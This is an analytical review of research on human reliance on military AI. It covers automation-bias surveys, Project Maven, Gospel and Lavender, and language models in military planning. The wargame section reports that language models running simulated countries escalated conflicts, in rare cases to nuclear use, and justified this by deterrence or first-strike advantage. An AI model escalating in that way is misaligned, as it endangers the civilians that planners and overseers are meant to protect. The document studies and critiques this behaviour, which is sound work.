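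Horowitz and Kahn gave each person a single score for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent for those at the top. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge are too impressed by it, and experts know when to question it.

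The fall at the highest scores is less certain than it looks. The 16 per cent appears to be the fitted curve's value at a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the same equation gives roughly 19 per cent, about the same as for beginners. Very few respondents knew much about AI, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

People can also change an answer without showing automation bias. Someone who wrongly calls a friendly aircraft hostile should change their answer when the AI corrects them. Respondents got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right on average, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of how reliance varies with background than of how many people trusted AI too much.

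Respondents whose general trust in AI was above average were substantially more likely to follow an AI that had undergone "extensive testing and training" than one still in testing. The description made less difference to respondents with low trust, so a test report may persuade a sceptical unit less than its commander expects.

### Whether West Point cadets behave like civilians

Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform differently on an identification task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

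The researchers concentrated on the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent). Those trials include ones in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. By both measures, cadets made this mistake less than half as often as civilians.

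Questionnaires alone would have shown little of the difference between the cadets and the young civilians, whose average scores on a scale of trust in AI were almost identical (0.61 and 0.59). Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but less likely to think it more accurate than people. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two.

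Kahn and colleagues report no such difference in algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. They put it at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, and conclude that people were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. This conclusion is doubtful, because many of the cadets counted as rejecting advice may have been right the first time and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who received correct advice and did not switch as rejecting it, and say they used only trials in which the AI had contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 trials with advice. The 516 they report is close to all of them, although the AI should have contradicted the cadet in only about half.

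The cause of the cadets' lower rate of automation bias is also unclear. They had military training and lessons on AI, but the researchers surveyed them three years after the civilians, and ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, though adjusting for this did not remove the difference in bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training was responsible. The simplest test would be to give some cadets the AI lessons a term earlier than others and compare the two groups.

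The comparison is still a good reason not to apply civilian error rates directly to soldiers, but it doesn't show whether the cadets' results apply to combat officers. The cadets were in no danger and spent about 12 minutes on an online survey in return for 0.1 per cent of their course marks.

### Senior officers' trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior command. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of a military AI used in a large war against a comparable power. Nine features varied at random between versions, including the AI's precision, its independence from human control and the number of civilians killed. Lushenko compared average ratings to estimate how much each feature affected trust, without asking officers directly.

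On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when people and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust rose to 0.70 at the highest precision and fell to 0.47 with the most civilian deaths. Lushenko had converted these figures from five-point ratings, on which moving from shared control to full autonomy lowered trust from about 3.7 to 3.4. This is a real difference, but the average officer still leaned slightly towards trusting fully autonomous AI.

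International regulation raised trust too. One officer wanted strike systems to exceed 95 per cent accuracy if no human could be held accountable. Even high accuracy would not be enough on its own if most of the system's alarms were false.

The large effect of civilian deaths may not be about trust in the ordinary sense. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But officers in the survey were told the outcome of using the AI before they rated it. An officer could believe that a weapon had worked exactly as designed and still give it a low score because it killed 2,000 civilians. Part of the result is therefore moral disapproval, which is worth measuring but does not predict whether the officer would believe the machine's next target label.

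The sample was also small. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, describes it as a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach) of nearly 100 officers. A month later, nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes took the same kind of survey. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially if the systems contributed a lot to the mission. One survey cannot show whether this is a lasting difference between generations or whether the cadets will grow more cautious once they have commanded people.

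An officer who gives a system a low trust rating may still approve its use. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, called this gap between approval and trust a serious problem. Whether it is serious depends on why the officer approves the system. An officer might approve a system despite disliking it because it tested better than the alternatives, which could be good judgement. Approval under pressure from superiors would be much more worrying, but researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from a trust score.

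### Bad advice that arrives instantly

Two laboratory studies from 2026 examined problems that a single trust rating would probably miss. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, had 17 people identify targets in poor light from a simulated drone. A marker around each object turned red or blue to show the AI's judgement. One AI answered immediately and was right 78 per cent of the time, while the other took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 per cent of the time.

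When the AI was wrong, participants identified 50.2 per cent of objects correctly with the instant version and 61.1 per cent with the delayed one. Baker and colleagues think instant advice produced "blind compliance", while a delay gave people time to form their own impression first. This is plausible, but speed and reliability varied together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Participants also had only 2.5 seconds to respond, and some may have answered before the delayed advice appeared, in which case it could not have misled them.

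When the AI's advice was correct, participants were right 87.1 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 90.3 per cent with the slow one. Weighting the results for correct and incorrect advice by how often each AI was right gives overall accuracy of about 79 per cent with the fast AI and 87 per cent with the slow one, compared with 78 and 90 per cent for the AIs alone. Human review helped when the AI was wrong, but with the slow AI it introduced more errors than it removed.

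The researchers also recorded brain activity and trained software to predict from it whether a person was looking at a target. When the fast AI was wrong, this software was right 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50.2 per cent for the participants themselves. Combining people's answers with the brain signals raised the accuracy of simulated eight-person teams, which the researchers assembled afterwards from individual results, from 74.1 to 81.8 per cent. The signals could help catch mistakes, but a commander should not treat them as a measure of trust, because they indicated what people had perceived, not how far people trusted the AI.

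### Blaming the wrong adviser

A commander may soon receive advice from several programs at once, which makes it harder to learn which one to believe. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with 26 video-game players. Each player had five aircraft to protect an aircraft carrier and attack an enemy one. One AI recommended how many to use for defence, and another how many for attack. A game lasted up to seven minutes, and players saw the final score at the end.

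The timing of defence affected the score most. Players did best when they launched defending aircraft late and gradually, but the defence adviser favoured sending several as soon as enemies arrived. After a bad result, players often delayed their attacks, which had less effect on the score, instead of changing how they defended. They may also have lost confidence in the wrong adviser.

Parakh and Feigh inferred this blame from changes in how people played. A player might have delayed an attack to keep aircraft in reserve, without blaming either adviser. Still, the difficulty is real for a headquarters that uses one program to find targets and another to assign weapons. After a failed strike, staff may not be able to tell which program was at fault, and could start overriding the better one.

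When one machine fails, people can also become suspicious of all the others. Lyons studied this "pull-down effect" in fighter pilots, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. In a swarm, it could lead an operator to recall 20 working drones because the 21st has a broken camera. The recall would be wasteful unless the drones share the fault, for example because all 21 run the same faulty software.

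### Errors that are too common

Under the stress of real danger, an operator may follow an aid because there is no time to think, or ignore it, as the Vincennes crew did with correct altitude data. Pilots who fly with Auto-GCAS face real danger but do not weigh its advice before it acts, while the students and cadets weighed advice in safety. Neither group was in the position of an officer with two minutes to judge a target.

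The AI in the experiments was also wrong much more often than an army would accept. Its advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft task, 37 per cent of the time in the Army's base-defence task, and 22 or 10 per cent of the time in the drone task. People who see that many errors have good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The laboratory results may therefore understate how often trained operators would follow a rare mistake by a very good system.

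Studying rare mistakes takes many trials. If an AI were wrong once in 1,000 identifications, the 236 cadets, with ten rounds each, would have encountered about two errors in total. Researchers would need around 100,000 trials to observe 100 errors. Armed forces could collect that many trials during routine training by occasionally inserting a false label and recording whether the crew noticed it. Airports already do something similar when their software adds a picture of a gun to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag.

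## AI target recognition in operations, 2017 to 2025

In laboratory studies, researchers set the AI's error rate and counted how often people followed its mistakes. Armies that use AI to find targets in war have published far less. Most of what outsiders know about the American Project Maven and the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender comes from officials promoting the software, journalists' interviews and survivors of strikes.

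### From boxes on a video to a map of the war

By 2017, American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, gave the example of five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. The Marine colonel Drew Cukor wanted software to search the footage first. He had a start-up build a $120,000 demonstration that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the demonstration persuaded the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, who approved the project in April 2017.

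Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, writes that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use Maven to target people and objects. Its public purpose was to sort drone footage.

The first algorithms went to the Middle East that December. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes how they drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings in video from a small ScanEagle drone, while analysts corrected the wrong labels. A second program calculated each object's coordinates and mapped it, which analysts had previously done by hand. The new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and some animals absent from the training videos, so the team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days.

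Special operations troops in Somalia received the software in the same month, found it useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help. The software detected a person hiding in bushes during one live raid whom none of the human screeners had seen.

Cukor argued that using AI in war before it was reliable was the only way to improve it and build soldiers' trust in it. He had a point about improvement, since use in the field revealed that nobody at the Pentagon had thought to account for animals. His argument about trust is weaker. Troops in Somalia quickly recognised that a system was bad and unplugged it. Early fielding is more dangerous when a system is right often enough for people to believe it, because they may discover its faults only after a strike.

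Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018. Google, an early partner, let its contract lapse after its employees protested. Cukor also wanted a single digital map on which a user could click a dot and get its coordinates for an attack. He took that idea to the data company Palantir, whose prototype became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested the system for targeting from 2020 and used it to help Ukraine from 2022. The Americans called what they passed on "points of interest" to avoid the word "target". They shared 70 on some days and 267 on one day. NATO acquired its own version in spring 2025.

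### What the operator sees and decides

The Maven Smart System is mainly a map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target, a yellow box appears around it. The operator can check the label, select the target and compare nearby aircraft or batteries by distance, fuel and time to strike. A recommendation algorithm can rank these options. The operator orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

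Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study of how the corps developed the Maven Smart System, adds that strike requests go through the chain of command for approval. Before the system was introduced, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate programs. Probasco considers that process slow and prone to error, and she is surely right. It may also have had an accidental benefit, because each person who copied a target into the next program had a chance to notice something odd about it.

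The person has to decide whether the software has labelled the object correctly, whether the object is a lawful target, and which weapon to use. The software helps a lot with the first and third decisions but much less with the second, because a fighter's truck and a farmer's truck can look identical. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency ran Maven's computer vision, acknowledged in May 2025 that telling combatants from non-combatants takes several "layers" of data (Defense One, 2025). An officer whom Manson interviewed described a less thorough process, in which he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

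### The published figures

Officials have released figures for Maven piecemeal. Other figures come from Manson's interviews, as reported in Kraus and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Two more come from the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) and Breaking Defense (2025).

| Date | Measure | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
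| December 2017 | Objects identified correctly in one drone's video | About 60%, then about 80% a week later | Government Executive |
| First models | Detection accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Early use in Somalia | Detections that were wrong | More than half | Kraus |
| 2023–24 | Staff in an exercise targeting cell | About 20, matching a cell of over 2,000 in the Iraq war | Probasco |
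| 2024 | Tanks identified correctly | About 60% in good weather, 30% in snow | Brennan Center |
| May 2025 | Time from sensing to engagement in an exercise | Cut from hours to minutes | Breaking Defense |

The accuracy figures don't form a trend, because they measure different things. Some measure the share of real targets a system finds, and others the share of its detections that are correct. If a system finds 60 of 100 tanks and half its detections are wrong, it will make 120 detections, 60 of them false. An analyst who checked every detection perfectly would still miss 40 tanks.

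Human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps identified targets correctly about 84 per cent of the time, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report. The Maven software is less accurate, but it can search images that analysts don't have time to check. If a set of images contains 100 tanks and the analysts have time for a tenth of the images, they will find about eight tanks, while the software will search all the images and find 60. This coverage makes Maven useful as long as somebody has time to remove its false detections.

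At the speed Army leaders hoped for, people might not have time to check each decision. The leaders hoped to use the system to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. In a cell of 20 people, with one person to a decision, that would allow 72 seconds for each. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. Nobody has published a matching figure for mistakes. CSIS nevertheless writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and supports this with measures of productivity. Manson, however, thinks the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding (GZERO Media, 2026).

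### The vehicle at Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were giving a man named Barakat a lift home after a day's work at an olive press. American helicopters attacked their vehicle. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

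Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, connects that role to Barakat's account. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack.

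Barakat told his story to the American broadcaster NPR, and Manson separately reported the detection. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Without those results, outsiders cannot tell what else the commander knew about the vehicle.

If the account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. Even a perfect detector would have produced the same alert, and the three men might have survived if the software had missed them. The fatal error was the judgement that people driving near the raid were enemies, which tests of how well Maven recognises vehicles would not reveal.

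### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also tried to look beyond single cases. Maven came to Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, and Airwars keeps records of alleged US strikes in the country. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after it, and Bot Mutiny summarises the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
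| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14 per cent to a little over 20, but with so few strikes this could easily be chance.

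American policy changed at the same time. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Until then, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces could mostly target only suspected members of the armed group Al Shabab who threatened the United States. Afterwards they could kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less prior coordination between agencies. The administration also stopped requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

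This spoils the comparison in two ways. The looser rules applied throughout the two years after Maven arrived, but also for about nine months of the two years before, so comparing the two periods does not cleanly compare the old rules with the new. Strikes had also begun to rise before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the year before, and Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year.

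A third problem is that troops decided early on to disconnect the software, so some of the strikes in the later period must have taken place while Maven was switched off. Nobody outside the military knows how many. *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the investigation (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the number of strikes Maven aided is classified.

Because of these gaps, the figures are consistent with Maven having either raised or lowered deaths per strike. If the new rules alone would have left the rate at 0.39, then something else, perhaps Maven, raised it by a third. If the new rules alone would have doubled the rate to 0.78, then something else, perhaps Maven, reduced it by a third.

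The counts are also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars put civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007 at between 71 and 139, while the US military admitted to two. The minimums in the 2026 comparison add up to 104 for only four of those years, so either Airwars's information or its way of counting must have changed. An analysis carried by Hiiraan Online calls Airwars's data important but warns that broad criteria can lead to other forces' strikes being attributed to the United States.

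Shabibi writes that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible", and he doesn't claim that Maven caused the deaths. He concludes more firmly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems correct, and it matters because supporters of the software had promised both. But his method could not have shown either harm or benefit. Only the Pentagon has the records for a fairer test, which would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules in the same months, and allow for the possibility that commanders used it for the harder targets.

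### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military used AI to recommend targets in Gaza on a much larger scale. Two of the publicly known systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites, and Lavender. According to people who used it, Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Gospel is the better documented of the two, because the military described it on its own website in November 2023. According to that description, the system rapidly extracts intelligence and gives an analyst a recommendation, which is meant to match the analyst's own identification completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that year that the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that its "machine" produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. He was comparing peacetime with a war, when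 many more people would have been looking for targets, so the software can't account for all of the increase.

Nearly everything known about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published their accounts in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The Israeli military responded in a statement to the Guardian.

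| Subject | The officers' testimony | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Errors | A check of several hundred names found about 10 per cent wrong | It gave no error rate |
| Review | About 20 seconds a name, mostly to confirm that the target was male | Analysts must examine each target independently |
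| Civilian deaths | In the first weeks, officers could accept 15 to 20 for one junior militant | Each strike requires an individual assessment of proportionality |

The military also said that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. This is hard to reconcile with a recorded lecture from February 2023, in which a colonel in its signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members from the characteristics of known ones. He added that people made the decisions. The lecture supports the officers' account of what the technology did, but neither it nor any published document supports the 20-second figure. The similar accounts from six people are substantial evidence, though the six might have had reasons to blame the software or their commanders for things they had done themselves.

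A 10 per cent error rate on 37,000 names, if taken at face value, means that 3,700 people were wrongly marked. If the check covered 300 names, sampling error alone would put the number between about 2,400 and 5,000. The rate would also apply only at the threshold the checkers used. The officers said that commanders sometimes lowered the score at which a person counted as a militant. Lowering it adds people for whom the evidence is weaker.

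The officers said the system picked up police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Most of these people would have been men, so checking for a man's voice would have caught few of these errors.

One officer working eight hours a day could have spent 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names in 26 days. Sixty officers could have spent 20 minutes on each in the same time. If the testimony is accurate, the brief reviews resulted from human decisions about staff and priorities, and Lavender did not require reviews to be so short. The Brennan Center, drawing on press investigations, likewise attributes insufficient checking partly to pressure on analysts to approve targets quickly. People also set the limits on civilian deaths, so Gaza's death toll is no better a measure of the software's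 effect than the Somali figures.

### How such aids could reduce civilian harm

Supporters of military AI think that better information would prevent many of the mistakes that kill civilians. They most often cite the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, but a member of its team later wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. The Air Force's inspector general had found that the drone's video showed a child about two minutes before the missile hit, though a viewer would have had to be looking for one. The claim is plausible but much too strong, because software that always looks for children might have raised an alarm in time, but it might also have missed a figure that trained people missed.

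Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski made a more careful version of the argument for CNA in 2022, in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. They started from the ways civilians are killed and looked for software that could interrupt each one. For example, it could warn that someone has walked into the target area since the last estimate, or that the vehicle on the screen may not be the one the analysts were following earlier. It could also recognise the emblem on a hospital roof. These alarms are meant to stop a strike, whereas Maven's yellow boxes mostly help to start one. The same computer vision can do either job, so the one an army funds first is a good indication of its priorities.

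A shared map could also help. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no wider picture of the airspace, and the Maven Smart System is meant to show friendly forces and civilian populations alongside possible targets. Another member of the Maven team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, went further and told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human." In the 2024 figures for tanks, however, the machine did worse than humans.

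The main difficulty, which Kraus raises, is that more efficient targeting may lead to more strikes. A targeting aid that halved deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes would increase total deaths by half. In Somalia, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the death toll at 25. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven was critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures.

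### From autonomous weapons to decision aids

Commentators mostly found Maven reassuring when the Pentagon first used it in war. CNAS's *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (2017) called it "a far cry from the Terminator approach" because it did not fire weapons. The worry at the time was about robots that would kill without a human decision, which governments were already discussing at the United Nations.

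Lewis (2018), an analyst at CNA, judged in *AI and Autonomy in War* that the commonly feared dangers of AI posed little real military risk, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process of human control. But he urged governments to discuss whether AI would make targeting decisions more opaque. He compared this problem to signature strikes, in which a force attacks unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern. Lavender, as the officers described it, came close to automating that practice.

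After Gaza, many more analysts examined the larger process that Lewis had found reassuring. A group of experts warned the UN in April 2025 of "profound risks" from AI-assisted targeting, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. In its submission that year, the Red Cross treated decision aids as a separate subject. If the officers described the 20-second check accurately, it would fail the Red Cross's condition that such aids must not replace human decisions.

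Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 study for SIPRI compared autonomous weapons with decision aids. They differ because a person must accept a decision aid's output, and if the accounts are right, people did so very quickly at Barisha and with Lavender. Probasco's 2024 study for CSET examined how the Army built the Maven Smart System but did not cover the system's risks. A year later, in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, she and her colleagues called for clear limits on what each aid is for and better training for the people who use it.

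Some soldiers doubt that the two categories are separate. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and expected all of it to eventually become automated. The rules still depend on the distinction. In November 2026, governments were deciding whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would not cover target-identification software like Maven, because the UN definition includes only systems that both select and strike a target.

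## Language models and software agents in military planning, 2023 to 2026

Maven's image classifiers label objects, while language models can write the documents a headquarters works from, such as summaries, orders and plans. These models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites press reports that in July 2023 the Pentagon was testing five of them on planning for a simulated conflict. By January 2026 the defence secretary wanted to give the leading commercial models to all three million of the department's personnel.

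### What a language model does for a planning staff

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river and reach a town by dawn. A search program first picks passages about the crossing from the headquarters' files, and a language model summarises them. The model then drafts courses of action, such as using the bridge, using a ferry site upstream, or splitting the force, and the staff can ask it to compare them. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), COA-GPT, a system from 2024, could draft courses of action within seconds from text or images, using military doctrine supplied with its instructions.

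A software agent goes further by operating other programs. It might send each route to a mapping tool, read back the travel time and reserve fuel trucks. An error can enter at any of these points:

| Step | A possible error | How a staff officer could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving reports | The summary relies on a bridge survey from before last week's flood | Open the survey and check its date |
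| Drafting options | The plan sends 60-tonne tanks over a 40-tonne bridge | Compare the vehicles' weights with the bridge's limit |
| Comparing options | The fastest plan comes first only because the request stressed speed | Change the priorities and see whether the order changes |
| Calling other software | The agent enters the wrong crossing and gets an accurate time for the wrong road | Read the log of what the agent entered |
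| Any of them | No option mentions the hospital beside the ferry site | List the questions a plan must answer before reading it |

An agent's mistakes can also take effect before anyone reads the plan. If the agent has reserved the wrong trucks, another unit may already be short of fuel.

### What the models leave out

Omissions like the missing hospital seem to be the most common problem. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines its problem before anyone proposes a plan. The models received ten to twelve documents about each of ten invented crises, and some of the documents were incomplete or contradicted one another. Another language model graded the resulting briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by military planners.

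The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the sixteen main models, briefs included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those drawn from several documents, and 33 per cent of those that the model had to infer. About 60 per cent of the missing points were plain omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent involved a false or unsupported statement. In one scenario the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". The phrase contains no obvious error, but a planner could not tell from it which governments to contact.

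Each brief contained three to five of the errors that the planners had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

It is hard to know how bad these scores are because no human staff took the test. A planning team needs a week or more to write one such brief and might miss a good deal too. The four planners who checked the grading agreed only moderately with one another. The 3,000-word limit caused some of the omissions, since scores rose when the researchers removed it. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference. Most of the research team work for Scale AI, which has developed military decision software for the US government.

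Reading a brief carefully is a poor way for a staff officer to check it. Writing down what the brief should contain before reading it would work better, though this takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

### Wargames played by language models

The best-known early study of language models in military decisions, by Rivera and colleagues, was about escalation. The study had eight copies of the same model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each turn, every copy wrote down its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran the game with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, starting with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

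All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even in the scenario that began calmly. They tended to build up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Their written explanations sometimes cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

The study by Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more restrained. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared expert humans with language models in wargame simulations and found that the two groups behaved differently. Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of their instructions probably affected the results. One of their models, GPT-4-Base, had not gone through the training that makes commercial models safer.

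These models are now several generations old. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes more recent simulations in which advanced models, playing rival national leaders, could respond strategically and weigh how a crisis might escalate. That is an improvement in skill but not evidence of restraint, because a leader who understands escalation well may use that understanding either to avoid a war or to threaten one. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests something closer to restraint by grading models' military decisions against checklists written by three experts in military law.

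A model could escalate a crisis by writing one careless paragraph in a brief, which is a more realistic danger than a planning staff asking it whether to launch nuclear weapons. In one of the MA-Bench crises, US forces are protecting Cuban civilians while planners prepare to overthrow the government in case the president orders it. A good brief has to keep the two missions separate, because merging them would make the protective mission look like the start of an invasion.

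### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the most direct comparisons of staffs with and without AI, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For two weeks at a time, programmers in Las Vegas write tools alongside battle managers, who coordinate aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then test the software in simulations.

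The figures below come from officials and participants, as reported in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*; The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*; Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*; and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

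| Round | Task | People alone | With AI tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Respond to problems such as an enemy target or a plane short of fuel | Comparison run | Seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions | Errors about equal |
| July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a known target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Errors about equal, by the official account |
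| September 2025 | Build complete courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | 48% of human options workable, 97% for the best tool |
| May 2026 | Identify an object, match a capability to it and plan a response | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figure published |

In April, US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

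The July figures are hard to reconcile. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, but in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, described a sixteen-fold increase. One airman put the human time at about ten minutes. Ten options against three is roughly a threefold increase, but the official figure was thirtyfold. The figures probably differ partly because they describe different companies' tools. Some may also cover only the software's running time, while others cover the time until a person had an answer.

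Officials also disagreed about the quality of the software's recommendations. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) reported in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". A tool might, for instance, recommend an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day. Both statements can be true if the people also made many mistakes. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent.

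By September the best tool had reached 97 per cent, on what looks like a harder task. Ohlund reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the winning company had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could use them, which explains part of the result. Weather, which had caused the software to make mistakes in July, was mostly missing from the September simulation, and staff added airfield closures and delays by hand, so a tool that ignored clouds might have lost fewer marks.

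The experiment's design put the people at a disadvantage. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to solve unfamiliar problems under pressure, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel. One had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the people's overall result. Comparing the best tool with the best human team would be fairer.

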